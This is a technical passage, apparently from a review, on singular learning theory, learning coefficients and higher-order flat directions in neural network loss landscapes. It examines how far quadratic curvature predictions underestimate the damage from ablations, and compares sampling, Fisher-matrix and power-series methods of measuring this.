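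The condition on the weights cannot simply be dropped. In the example of the redundant parts, let p = 1 − a and q = 1 − b, so that the loss is p²q². Multiplying p by a constant and dividing q by it leaves the loss unchanged. Subtracting this one symmetry would leave d = 1 and, with r = 0, give a tighter bound of 1/4, but the true coefficient is 1/2. Graziani's argument does not apply because it needs a symmetry that moves every full set of weights, and this one does not move the point p = q = 0. Counting both weights gives the correct value, (2 + 0)/4 = 1/2.

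### Equal coefficients, unequal damage

In the table, t is the change in each weight that moves, and the last column gives the loss after moving in a straight line along a flat direction.

| Loss | r | λ | m | After a straight move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2$, with $w_2$ unused | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| $(ab-1)^2$ at (1, 1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | t⁴ along the tangent |
| $(1-a)^2(1-b)^2$ at (1, 1) | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 0 along either axis, t⁴ along the diagonal |
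| $w_1^4+w_2^4$ at (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | t⁴ along either axis, 2t⁴ along the diagonal |

All four have the same learning coefficient. In the curved valley, taking ab − 1 as a coordinate turns the loss into a single square, which gives λ = r/2, as for the unused weight. This is easy to check for the ring (x² + y² − 1)², where the region with loss below ε is an annulus of area 2π√ε when ε is less than 1. The valley's bend does not affect the exponent, so λ = r/2 does not show that a straight move is safe.

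For the redundant parts, the loss p²q² is below ε where |pq| < √ε. Within the square where p and q run from −1 to 1, this region is a cross with tapering arms, and its area is

$$4\sqrt\varepsilon + 2\sqrt\varepsilon\,\log(1/\varepsilon).$$

The logarithm indicates that the multiplicity is 2. Here r/2 is 0 and λ is 1/2, so the coefficient reveals structure that the Hessian misses, but it doesn't identify which ablation is harmful. The sum of fourth powers has the same r and λ, yet moving along a single axis does damage there, whereas removing one redundant part here does none.

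Detecting this structure requires comparing λ with r/2 at the same point, because comparing λ between different points can mislead in either direction. On an arm of the cross, for instance at a = 1 and b = 1/2, the loss is locally a single square across the arm, with r = 1 and λ = 1/2. Moving to the centre lowers the rank to 0 and creates higher-order directions, but λ does not change. In the network with outputs a and ab, λ falls from 1 at weights where a is not zero to 1/2 at a = b = 0, even though the loss there, a²(1 + b²), has no higher-order directions.

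One also cannot infer the loss's order of growth from λ. Graziani's small network with output b·a²x² has a loss proportional to a⁴b², which is Lau and colleagues' illustration with the weights renamed. At zero weights, λ is 1/4 and the loss grows at sixth order along the diagonal. The loss $w_1^6+w_2^6$ also grows at sixth order along the diagonal, but its λ is 1/3. The first loss has the lower λ because it stays at zero along both axes.

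### Coefficients that have been worked out

Exact coefficients are known for few neural networks, but some of them show where higher-order directions occur. One of Muta and Imaizumi's examples is a two-layer linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs, which gives it 26 weights. The target function needs only one hidden unit, and there are different ways for the other to contribute nothing to the output.

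Half the Hessian's rank equals λ when the spare unit has only outgoing weights (rank 14, λ = 7) or only incoming weights (rank 21, λ = 10.5). When both sets of weights are zero, the rank is 12 but λ is 7. From that point, giving the unit only incoming or only outgoing weights changes nothing. Giving it both, each of size t, changes the output by order t² and raises the loss at fourth order. The remainder R is the squared length of the vector of nine outgoing weights times the squared length of the vector of two incoming weights. Alone, these factors would have coefficients 9/2 and 1. The product takes the smaller one, so λ = 12/2 + 1 = 7.

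This is a higher-order direction with the same cross-shaped structure as the redundant parts. But moving along it means turning on a unit whose weights are already zero, and setting weights to zero cannot do that. Higher-order structure can matter in an ablation only if it occurs at weights that contribute to the network's computation.

Two results for polynomial networks suggest that it often doesn't. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derived λ for networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. At typical weights, with no dead units, λ is half the number of dimensions in which the network's function can vary locally. For K hidden units, d inputs and p outputs, this is usually K(d + p − 1)/2, as long as K is not too large. A network with 14 inputs, 7 outputs and 10 hidden units has 210 weights, and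 its λ would be 100. The ten missing dimensions come from rescaling each hidden unit, multiplying its incoming weights by a constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the square of that constant. Here λ = r/2. Cullen and colleagues caution that special solutions, such as those whose units satisfy extra algebraic relations, can have fewer than K(d + p − 1) dimensions.

Even at these typical weights, a flat straight move can destroy a unit. Raising its incoming weights by a fraction t and lowering its outgoing weights by 2t has no first-order effect, but it multiplies the unit's contribution by

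$$(1+t)^2(1-2t) = 1-3t^2-2t^3 .$$

At t = 1/2 the outgoing weights are zero and the contribution is gone, although the quadratic prediction is zero too.

Graziani identifies two families of polynomial networks in which no full set of weights has a drop in rank. The first has a single hidden layer, no wider than the input and no narrower than the output, with activations of degree 3 or more. Degree 2 is enough if the hidden layer is exactly as wide as the output. In the second, all activations have the same, extremely high degree. In both families the coefficient at full weights is half the number of weights left after removing symmetries, with multiplicity 1, so higher-order directions can occur only at degenerate weights. Neither family includes ReLU networks. The result also counts outputs as equal only if they agree on every input, so it does not cover flat directions that a finite dataset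 could create.

Graziani mainly studies the singular points of the set of functions that such a network can compute. At a *cusp*, the derivative of the map from weights to functions loses rank at some of the corresponding weights. At a *node*, separate families of weights compute the same function. A cusp lowers the learning coefficient, provided that the weights in question are interior and that only finitely many weight settings, up to symmetry, compute a typical function. A node without such a loss of rank doesn't change the coefficient, because the coefficient depends only on the immediate surroundings of each set of weights. For example, one singular function in the paper comes from three separate families of weights, and its coefficient is 4, the ordinary value for a network with 8 dimensions after accounting for symmetries.

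### The toy model of superposition

The toy model of superposition is a network with nonlinear units and known coefficients. It compresses several features into fewer dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies the version with two hidden dimensions. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and each input x contains a single active feature. Each feature has a column of W, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. At many critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon.

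With six features there are 18 weights, counting the biases.

| Arrangement | Flat directions | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 4 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 1 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 1 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

In the 5-gon, the sixth arrow has length zero and a negative bias, so the sixth output is always off. The 5⁺-gon has a bias of 1/12 there instead, which keeps the output on. In models with enough features, the corresponding coefficients are 10 for the 7-gon and 11.5 for the 8-gon.

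These critical points are *minimally singular*: in suitable local coordinates the loss is a constant plus a sum of squares of some of the coordinates, and the others do not appear. In the notation of the splitting lemma, R is zero, and λ is half the number of curved directions. The flat direction that all three share comes from rotating the whole arrangement. The 5-gon has three more, two for the sixth arrow and one for its bias, which is why its coefficient is lower by 3/2. (Chen and colleagues apply the term after removing the rotation and reserve "non-degenerate" for points with no other flat direction, such as the 6-gon here. The relation λ = r/2 is the same.)

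Together, the coefficients and losses predict that the Bayesian posterior will favour the 5-gon, which has the lower coefficient, for small datasets and the 6-gon, which has the lower loss, for larger ones. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, the change came between 600 and 700 data points. The 5⁺-gon, which has the same coefficient as the 6-gon but a higher loss, stayed rare. The theory's predictions about these minima concern how probability is distributed over weights.

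Straight moves from the same minima can still increase the loss. A straight move of size α along the tangent of the rotation multiplies WᵀW by 1 + α², as in the two-layer linear network. The loss has no first-order response to this stretching, so it rises at fourth order in α.

The sixth bias of the 5-gon shows a different problem. Suppose the sixth arrow has length 0.5 instead of zero, and the bias is −1. The sixth output is then zero on every input, and small changes to the bias don't affect it. Setting the bias to zero turns the output on, and it becomes 0.25x when the sixth feature has the value x. A fourth-order correction would have missed this change as well, because all the derivatives along the bias were zero.

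The theory also does not cover some points in ReLU networks, such as the 4-gon, where the loss is not analytic and its second derivatives depend on the direction of approach. For four features, Chen and colleagues therefore list coefficients of 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 for different regions around it. Muta and Imaizumi tested their rank bound on small networks, using estimated coefficients. With the smooth GELU activation, 2λ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large Hessian eigenvalues, but the ReLU results did not clearly support the bound.

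### Why λ does not give the damage of an ablation

Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ and m unchanged. This is an advantage in a measure of model complexity, which should not depend on how the weights are written down, but it is a problem for predicting the effect of an ablation. For example, straightening the valley ab = 1 removes the t⁴ increase in loss from a straight move along it but leaves λ at 1/2, so no formula that uses only λ and m can give the increase in both sets of coordinates.

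The limit ε → 0 also removes information about size. The losses 0.001w⁴ and 1,000w⁴ both have λ = 1/4, but at w = 1 they differ by a factor of a million. That factor affects the constant c, which λ does not include. Muta and Imaizumi come closer to describing finite distances by bounding how many distinguishable loss functions lie within a distance δ of a global minimum. Their bound has 2λ as an exponent, but it applies only to differences larger than a constant times δ². A flat move of length δ changes the outputs by an amount of order δ², so its effect can fall below that threshold.

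The coefficient at the starting point may reveal little about the effect of a large weight change, as a model that Lau and colleagues constructed for another purpose shows. Its output is $w^8f_1(x) + (1-w^8)f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are fixed functions. At w = 0 the model computes $f_2$, the behavioural loss grows as w¹⁶, and λ = 1/16. Increasing w to 1/2 moves the output by only 1/256 of the difference between the two functions, but increasing it to 1 moves the output all the way to $f_1$. An ablation moves w from 1 to 0 instead. At w = 1 the curvature is ordinary and λ = 1/2, and the quadratic prediction is 64 times the true damage.

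The theory gives a reason to expect flat directions in a trained network, because at equal loss the posterior favours minima with a lower learning coefficient λ. This preference is much weaker for higher-order directions than for those in which the loss can stay constant. Replacing a curved direction with a separate quartic one lowers λ by 1/4, while replacing it with a free direction or the tangent of a curved valley lowers it by 1/2. The result is about Bayesian learning, but Lau and colleagues suspect that it also holds for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training on small random batches of data. Cullen and colleagues distinguish Bayesian learning from training by gradient descent, since the theory describes what happens as the dataset grows, not as training continues on a fixed one.

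Some of the theory's technical conditions are easier to meet with the behavioural loss than with a training loss. Among other things, the theory requires that all the best-fitting weights give the same output distribution, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable such conditions are for real data. They hold automatically if the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly, as it can when the targets are the network's own outputs. The remaining difficulty is that the limit reflects only exact degeneracy, as Bushnaq and colleagues note. A very small quadratic term changes a coefficient of 1/4 to 1/2, even if the quartic term causes nearly all the damage over the distance an ablation moves the weights.

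## Measuring flat directions at the scale of an ablation

To show how much a tiny quadratic term can mislead, Bushnaq and colleagues use a single weight w, at a minimum at w = 0, whose loss is

$$L(w) = c^2w^2 + w^4$$

for some small constant c. A network with the two outputs cw and w² has exactly this behavioural loss. The curvature at zero is 2c², so the quadratic prediction for a move of length t is c²t². With c = 0.1, a move of length 1 has a predicted loss of 0.01 and an actual loss of 1.01.

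The quadratic and quartic terms are equal at t = c. More generally, if the loss along a direction is at² + bt⁴, they are equal at the *crossover distance* $t_\times=\sqrt{a/b}$, and the actual loss is $1+(t/t_\times)^2$ times the quadratic prediction. This factor is about 1.1 at a third of the crossover distance, 2 at the crossover distance, and 101 at ten times the crossover distance. If the next term is bt⁶ instead, the crossover distance is $(a/b)^{1/4}$ and the factor is $1+(t/t_\times)^4$, which is 10,001 at ten times the crossover distance. A small prediction is therefore reassuring only if the ablation vector is short compared with the crossover distance.

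At a minimum, the loss can have a cubic term along a direction with a little curvature, but not along an exactly flat one. If a single output changed by cw + w², the loss would be (cw + w²)². For c = 0.1 this is 1.21 at w = 1 and 0.81 at w = −1, and it returns to zero at w = −0.1. As long as the third derivatives of the outputs are negligible, the loss stays between $at^2(1-t/t_\times)^2$ and $at^2(1+t/t_\times)^2$, where $t_\times=\sqrt{a/b}$ and b is the quartic coefficient computed from the second derivatives of the outputs. The cubic term can change the loss greatly near the crossover, but at ten times the crossover it can only move the factor of 101 to somewhere between 81 and 121.

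### A learning coefficient at finite tolerance

Bushnaq and colleagues adapt the learning coefficient to this situation by not taking the limit. With V(ε) the low-loss volume as before, they define

$$\lambda(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon\,\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\log V(\varepsilon),$$

which is the slope of log V against log ε at the chosen tolerance. In the example, V(ε) is twice the distance at which the loss reaches ε. So λ(ε) is the reciprocal of the slope of log loss against log distance, and solving for that distance gives

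$$\lambda(\varepsilon)=\frac14\left(1+\frac{c^2}{\sqrt{c^4+4\varepsilon}}\right).$$

For c = 0.1 the values are as follows.

| Distance | Predicted loss | Actual loss ε | Slope of log loss | λ(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.00000101 | 2.02 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 3.00 | 0.333 |
| 0.3 | 0.0009 | 0.009 | 3.80 | 0.263 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 3.98 | 0.251 |

The coefficient falls from 1/2 to 1/4 as the tolerance ε rises past c⁴, which is 0.0001 here. When ε is far below c⁴, the loss is about c²w², so it stays below ε when |w| is less than √ε/c, and the volume is about 2√ε/c. When ε is far above c⁴, the quartic term dominates and the volume is about 2ε^{1/4}.

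The paper gives different values for two of these quantities. It places the change at a tolerance of c^{1/4}, which is 0.56 for c = 0.1, and gives the small-loss volume as 2√ε/c², which is ten times too large. Under the paper's threshold, a tolerance of 0.01 would be well inside the quadratic regime, but λ(0.01) is already 0.26. The corrected threshold strengthens the example's point, because the quadratic term loses its influence at a much lower loss.

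Twice λ(ε) is the *effective parameter count* at tolerance ε. In the example it falls from 1 to 1/2. In a network with many such weights, each with its own c, the count would fall by about 1/2 each time the tolerance rose past another weight's c⁴. Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that this count is the number of parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour up to noise of size ε, if the description does not depend on how the weights are written down.

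How to choose ε is an open problem. One suggestion is to base the choice on the research question. For example, someone comparing networks trained on one task from different random starting points could set ε near the variance between those networks. In Bayesian learning, the size of the dataset sets a scale, because the factor $e^{-nL}$ in the posterior is small once the loss is well above 1/n. With c = 0.1, the quadratic term therefore starts to shape the posterior only after roughly 10,000 data points.

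For an ablation, the natural choice of ε is the largest increase in loss one would accept. If that is 0.01, the weight in the example can move about 0.31 before the loss rises that much, while the quadratic prediction would allow a move of 1. But λ(ε) for a whole network combines all the directions in weight space, and an ablation moves the weights along only one. Other measurements are needed to find how the loss grows in that direction.

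### The slope of the loss along a line

The simplest method is to move the weights by tv for a series of distances t, each a fixed multiple of the last, and measure the behavioural loss at each. When the loss is plotted against t on logarithmic axes, the slope is 2 where a quadratic term dominates, 4 where a quartic term does, and 6 where a sixth-order term does. The crossover distance is where the slope changes from 2 to 4.

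Measuring the loss at each distance takes one run of the network over the data and no derivatives. Measuring the ablation itself also takes one run, so scanning ten distances is an inefficient way to find an ablation's effect. The scan is more useful for finding out why a prediction failed, or how much of a component can be removed before the damage begins.

At short distances, rounding can hide changes in the loss. 32-bit numbers resolve relative changes of about 10⁻⁷, so if an output of about 1 changes by t², the computed value doesn't change until t is around 0.0003. In a 16-bit format that many language models use, the limit is just under 1%, so t has to be nearly 0.1. A direction can therefore appear exactly flat over a range where the loss grows as t⁴.

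The scan cannot distinguish a curved valley from a higher-order direction, since the valley ab = 1 and the two redundant parts both give a loss of exactly t⁴. This distinction does not matter for predicting the effect of an ablation.

Extrapolation is riskier because a ReLU unit may switch on only near the end of the line, as with the sixth bias of the 5-gon. A slope measured over the first half may therefore give no information about the second half.

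### Second derivatives of the outputs

The quartic coefficient of a flat direction depends on q(x), the second derivative of the outputs along it. A program can compute q(x) exactly, without the rounding problem, by carrying a short power series through the network. Suppose that the ablation changes a weight matrix from W to W + tV, and that the activations entering it are $h_0+th_1+t^2h_2$. Multiplying and dropping everything beyond t² gives the three terms

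$$Wh_0,\qquad Wh_1+Vh_0,\qquad Wh_2+Vh_1 .$$

This takes five matrix products instead of one. Nonlinear functions applied to single numbers add little computation, and each product of activations in an attention layer takes six multiplications instead of one. The whole calculation therefore takes about as much computation as five or six ordinary runs of the network, and it needs no backward pass or matrix of second derivatives. At the output, the coefficient of t is J(x)v and the coefficient of t² is ½q(x).

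Taking the entire ablation vector δ as the direction gives an estimate that includes both:

$$\frac1n\sum_x \big\lVert J(x)\delta+\tfrac12 q(x)\big\rVert^2 .$$

This estimate is never negative, and it reduces to the quadratic prediction when q is zero. For the tangent move in the valley ab = 1 with t = 1, it gives the correct loss of 1, whereas the quadratic prediction is 0. It also corrects the quadratic overestimate of 4 for removing both weights from (1, 1). The first-order change of −2 and the second-order change of +1 sum to −1, which gives the correct loss of 1.

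The calculation saves no compute for a single component, because one run would measure the same ablation directly. It could save a lot for combinations. First-order changes add across components and q is quadratic in δ, so the values for single components and pairs determine the estimate for every larger set.

The estimate fails when the ablation changes the outputs through terms above second order. With three redundant parts, for example, the output is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), and removing a fraction t of each part raises the loss by t⁶. J and q are both zero at the trained weights, so the estimate is zero, but removing all three parts completely raises the loss by 1.

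Adding a higher-order term can make the estimate worse. For the path of ten linear layers whose weights all shrink by a fraction t, the second-order approximation to the change in output is −10t + 45t² times the original output. At t = 0.1 this gives an estimated loss of 0.30, much closer to the true 0.42 than the quadratic prediction. At t = 1 the true loss is 1, but the estimate is 1,225, which is further off than the quadratic prediction of 100. Higher derivatives at the trained weights are still local information, and whether they help depends only on the size of the move relative to the network's nonlinearity.

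### Estimating the learning coefficient by sampling

Lau and colleagues estimate the local learning coefficient by wandering around the trained weights at random and recording how far the loss rises. The sampled weights follow the distribution

$$p(w)\propto \exp\Big(-\frac{n}{\log n}L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-\theta^*\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on n data points and γ sets the strength of a pull back towards θ\*. The sampler takes small steps. Each consists of a downhill move computed on a random batch of data, a pull towards θ\* and some Gaussian noise. After an initial stretch that it discards, the estimate is

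$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\log n}\big(\text{average of } L_n(w)-L_n(\theta^*)\big).$$

If the volume V(ε) within tolerance ε is proportional to ε^λ and the pull is weak, the samples' excess loss averages λ log n / n. The formula multiplies this average by n / log n, which gives λ.

The same calculation shows that the sampler works at a finite tolerance, of order log n / n. For the one-weight loss with c = 0.1, a perfect sampler with no pull would estimate the coefficient as 0.30 with 10,000 data points and 0.44 with a million, although the true value is 1/2. The estimate therefore depends on a scale that the sampling formula fixes for other reasons, though this is not necessarily a defect for someone interested in ablations.

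The pull has an effect of its own. In a direction where the loss is purely quadratic with curvature h, the sampler returns

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{h}{h+\gamma\log n/n}$$

instead of 1/2. Directions with curvature well below γ log n / n hardly count, and a strong pull can also keep the samples from reaching the distance at which a quartic term would show.

Each sample takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training. Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, whose exact coefficients are known, and found it accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights, including at minima found by training. No exact value exists for ResNet18, an image classifier, so they compared networks that differed in one training setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimates and better test accuracy.

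The estimate is also a single number for the whole network, or at best for a subset of weights such as a layer, so it is no better than λ at identifying which ablation is harmful.

### The decay of the Fisher matrix

If the outputs change by $t^ku(x)$ along a direction, their rate of change is $kt^{k-1}u(x)$. The Fisher matrix averages the squares of such rates, so along that direction it should go to zero as $t^{2(k-1)}$ near the flat point at $t = 0$. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, proves this for statistical models in general and uses it to measure $k$. Shirodkar defines a *dead direction* as one along which the Fisher matrix goes to zero, and its *KL order* $k$ as half the power of $t$ at which the KL divergence grows, so a quartic direction has $k = 2$.

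The measurement consists of computing $v^\top F(\theta^*+tv)v$ at a series of distances t and fitting its slope α on logarithmic axes. Then k = 1 + α/2, and the direction on its own has a learning coefficient of 1/(2k). Each distance requires one first-order derivative along v, which takes about as many matrix products as three runs of the network. Rounding affects this derivative less than it affects the loss, because in a quartic direction the derivative shrinks in proportion to t, while the loss shrinks in proportion to t⁴.

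Away from θ\*, the Fisher matrix is no longer the Hessian of the behavioural loss. For a single output that changes by t², the loss is t⁴ and its second derivative is 12t², but the Gauss–Newton part is only 8t². The missing third depends on the difference between the changed and original outputs, which is zero at θ\*. Both 12t² and 8t² grow as t², so the error does not affect k.

Shirodkar tested the method on three families of models with a known order of k = 2, for which the slope should be 2.

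| Model | Measured slope | Recovered coefficient (true value 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian components merging into one | 1.994 | 0.250 |
| Three Gaussian components, two of them merging | 1.994 | 0.250 |
| Linear network with layers of width 6, 8 and 4 | 1.96 ± 0.07 | 0.253 ± 0.004 |

The two mixtures are a better test than the linear network, where the procedure selected the eigenvalue whose exponent was closest to the predicted one, making agreement less surprising. A separate test used small two-layer autoencoders, with predicted slopes of 2 in one layer and 4 in the other. The fitted slopes were within 1.5% of these values for t up to 0.3. When the range was extended to t = 2, they ranged from 2.05 to 2.13 in one layer and from 3.91 to 4.17 in the other, so the leading order still describes moves of order 1 fairly well in these models.

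The method can fail without warning when it is applied to a training run instead of a deliberate move. Many programs compute the covariance of the loss gradients, which matches the Fisher matrix only if the residuals are the size of the noise assumed in the model. With a squared-error loss and no noise, the residuals shrink as the weights approach the minimum. In a two-layer network, the covariance can then follow a clean straight line with slope 6 where the Fisher matrix has slope 2, so a good fit does not guarantee the right order.

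In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) scans outward from a single set of trained weights, so the method needs no training run. It takes the directions from two matrices, the averaged products of a layer's input activations and those of the gradients passed back to the layer. Near-zero eigenvalues of these matrices indicate weights that the network does not use. The program then fits a straight line over different ranges of t and keeps the range with the best fit. On hidden units that Shirodkar built with zero incoming and outgoing weights, the scan returned the correct orders of 2, 3 and 4 for three activation functions.

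The scan needs a candidate direction, because a random one almost always has ordinary curvature. An ablation vector can provide one, but its direction is seldom perfectly flat. If the vector has a small component ε along a curved direction, then for k = 2 that component dominates the Fisher matrix at distances below about ε, and the slope there is zero. The same happens in the one-weight example with outputs cw and w². The average squared rate is c² + 4w², which is level for small w and grows as w² once w is well above c/2. Shirodkar's definition excludes such a weight from the dead directions however small c is, even though its quartic term causes nearly all the damage at the scale of an ablation. The second method discards the shortest distances to avoid contamination, which also makes the measurement more relevant to an ablation.

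Curved valleys are a harder case because a straight move along the tangent of a symmetry gives a slope of 2, just like a quartic direction. Shirodkar separates the two by size. In a vision transformer, the Fisher matrix along one symmetry of the attention layers was a million times smaller than along an ordinary direction. That test depends on the symmetry having a small effect. It could not separate the valley ab = 1 from the two redundant parts, because both have an output of exactly 1 − t² along the line. The full matrix does distinguish them. In the valley, it keeps an eigenvalue of about 2 however small t is, because the direction across the valley stays steep, while the largest eigenvalue for the redundant parts is 2t².

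The smallest eigenvalue decays at the same rate whether a network has one dead direction of order k or twenty, so its decay rate cannot be used to count them. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) therefore also uses a volume computed from the Fisher matrix. The logarithm of this volume changes in proportion to the number of independent dead directions.

### Sampled covariances in place of the inverse Hessian

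Curvature also causes trouble in training data attribution, which estimates how a network would change if a training example counted for more or less. A classical influence function estimates this by multiplying the gradient of that example's loss by the inverse of the Hessian, and then by the gradient of the quantity to be predicted. Flat directions make the Hessian impossible to invert, and the usual remedy is to add a small constant to its diagonal, as Hassibi and Stork did for pruning.

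Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian. They sample weights around the trained network with the same kind of sampler as Lau and colleagues, record the losses on a training example and a test example at each sample, and take the negative covariance of the two losses. To leading order this equals the classical formula with the added constant, but the covariance also depends on the higher-order shape of the loss.

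The difference can be large in a nearly flat direction. For the one-weight loss with c = 0.1 and 1,000 training examples, the inverse Hessian gives a response to a small push about five times as large as the one given by the sampled covariance. This is because the quartic term limits how far the weight moves but does not affect the Hessian at zero.

Kreer and colleagues compared their sampling method with EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the inverse Hessian. They retrained image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and checked which method better predicted the resulting test losses. The two performed about equally, though sampling did slightly better on smaller datasets. EK-FAC was about five times faster on these networks, which had roughly 2 million weights. Sampling was about a hundred times faster on the largest language models they timed, but retraining those models to check the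 predictions would have taken too much compute. In a fine-tuning test on a language model with 14 million weights, sampling did worse than EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling from language models.

These results show that sampling can replace the Hessian in practice. They are only weak evidence that higher-order terms mattered, because a method that uses only curvature performed equally well. Leaving out some training examples may also move the weights much less than an ablation does, in which case a quadratic approximation would tend to be more accurate.

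### Curvature and sampling compared on trained networks

*NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2024) compares stochastic gradient descent with natural gradient descent, which multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix and so takes larger steps in flatter directions. The networks classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. After each pass through the data, the researchers estimated the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of all its curvatures, and used sampling to estimate the learning coefficient.

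Natural gradient descent gave higher values of both across a range of network sizes. Adding a larger constant to the Fisher matrix, which makes the method more like ordinary gradient descent, lowered the estimated coefficient. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network by ordinary gradient descent until the coefficient settled, then switched one copy to natural gradient descent. The coefficient of that copy often rose. Raising the learning rate of ordinary gradient descent a hundredfold did not have this effect.

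The two measures agreed on which method gave the more degenerate network, but the learning coefficient levelled off while the Hessian trace kept falling. A quadratic loss can explain this without quartic terms, because halving every curvature halves the trace but leaves the learning coefficient unchanged. The steepest directions contribute most of the trace, but each adds only about 1/2 to the sampler's estimate of the coefficient, however steep it is.

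A fairer comparison would use a curvature measure that counts directions as the sampler does. Shirodkar computes such a measure by summing ½h/(h + γ) over the estimated curvatures h, where the constant γ keeps the smallest curvatures from contributing much. Across networks trained with seven optimizers, the measure's rank correlation with the sampled coefficient was 0.82 for the feed-forward blocks and 0.79 for the attention blocks. The correlation was only 0.29 for a plain count of ranks or dead units.

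If the loss were exactly quadratic, the sampler would return this sum, except for the scaling of γ. Curvature alone could therefore account for much of the agreement. A rank correlation also does not measure how far the two values differ in size, which is where higher-order terms would appear. An exactly quartic direction adds nothing to the sum but up to 1/4 to the sampled coefficient. A slightly curved direction, such as the weight with c = 0.1, can add nearly 1/2 to the sum but only 0.30 to the sampled coefficient. These two errors have opposite signs, so they could cancel in a whole network.

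## Whether trained networks have such directions

The argument from flat directions depends on what happens in single directions, which a measure summed over a whole network can hide. The argument's first two premises are that trained networks have flat directions and that the outputs change at higher order along some of them. Kühn and Rosenow provide the most detailed evidence for the first premise. They trace most of a network's flat directions to symmetries of the linear network with the same weights. In their account, a nonlinearity breaks these symmetries only weakly, so it adds little curvature.

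### How a nonlinearity adds curvature

Kühn and Rosenow's two-layer model has 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, for a total of 460 weights. It imitates a teacher, a network of the same shape with random weights. They calculate the Hessian at the teacher's weights, so the loss is a behavioural loss, up to a constant factor. The activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 1 − s, so the network is linear at s = 0 and an ordinary ReLU network at s = 1.

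When s is 0, the curvature is zero in 400 directions, one for each entry of a 20 × 20 matrix acting between the layers. As s grows, 20 of these curvatures stay at zero, because rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves a ReLU network unchanged too. Three others rise until they are about as large as the 60 that were large from the start. The rest grow in proportion to s² until s is almost 1.

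The square comes from the output gradients. The activation function equals (1 − s/2)z + (s/2)|z|, so the network is a weighted sum of a linear network and an absolute-value network with the same weights, and

$$J(x) = \big(1-\tfrac s2\big)J_{\text{lin}}(x) + \tfrac s2\,J_{\text{abs}}(x).$$

If v is a flat direction of the linear network, the first term contributes nothing along v. The curvature along v is then an average of the square of the remaining term, so it is s²/4 times the curvature of the absolute-value network along v.

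Kühn and Rosenow also measured how much of each eigenvector's squared length at s = 1 lies in the 400-dimensional flat subspace of the linear network. This overlap was near 1 for the eigenvectors with low curvature and near 0 for most of those with the highest curvature, while a random vector would average 0.87. In a three-layer version, the overlap for the highest-curvature eigenvectors levelled off at about 0.2, and most curvatures departed from the s² law before s reached 1.

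A straight move along a symmetry that bends raises the loss at fourth order even in the linear network. This fourth-order increase remains as s goes to zero, while the quadratic increase vanishes as s², so the crossover distance, where the two are equal, shrinks in proportion to s. The closer the network is to linear, the shorter the distance at which the quadratic prediction fails for such a move. At s = 1, one cannot predict the outcome from this argument and would have to measure the loss.

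### A network trained on photographs

The network of 410,880 weights is a ReLU network that Kühn and Rosenow trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It takes 3,072 numbers as input, has two hidden layers of 128 units and reaches 53% accuracy on new photographs, which is normal for such a simple design. Before training, they rescaled the inputs so that the 100 directions with the most variance, which account for 90% of the total, had equal variance and the others had much less. Adding the same constant to all ten logits doesn't change the probabilities, so there are effectively nine outputs. A linear network with these weights would then have 100 × 9 = 900 curved directions.

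The trained network matched this count. Apart from nine outliers, its 900 steepest eigenvectors had almost no overlap with the linear network's flat subspace. A random vector would have an overlap of 0.998, because that subspace fills almost all of the weight space. Only the 5,000 steepest eigenvectors could be computed. They cover 95% of the linear network's 900 curved dimensions, so the remaining 405,880 eigenvectors together cover the equivalent of only 45. On average, these remaining eigenvectors must lie almost entirely in the flat subspace, though a few could be exceptions. When the inputs were not rescaled, the coverage was 88% and the sharp boundary at 900 disappeared.

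The paper's supplement divides the flat subspace into four groups. The last column of the table follows from how each group enters the linear network's output.

| Flat directions of the linear network | Number | Effect of a long straight move in the linear network |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer changes that the later layers cancel | 350,336 | none |
| Exchanges between neighbouring layers | 32,768 | often a second-order change in the outputs |
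| Responses to inputs with little variance | 26,748 | none if the variance is zero |
| Equal shifts of all ten logits | 128 | none |

Only the exchanges between layers bend, and they make up 8% of all directions. If the trained network behaved like its linear counterpart at every distance, most of its flat directions would be harmless in an ablation. But a large change to the first layer's weights changes which ReLU units are active, and the later layers may then no longer cancel its effect. Of the four groups, only the equal shifts of the logits are certain to stay harmless, because no ReLU follows the last layer.

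Kühn and Rosenow did not measure the loss after any finite change to this network's weights, so their results do not show how far its flat directions stay flat. They used the Hessian of the training loss at a point near a minimum, but not exactly at one, where training had stopped. Their comparison also cannot identify higher-order directions, because a linear network whose weight matrices have full rank has none. Symmetries need not be the only source of flatness, since Arjevani also finds flat directions that no symmetry produces.

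### Directions that are flat only to second order

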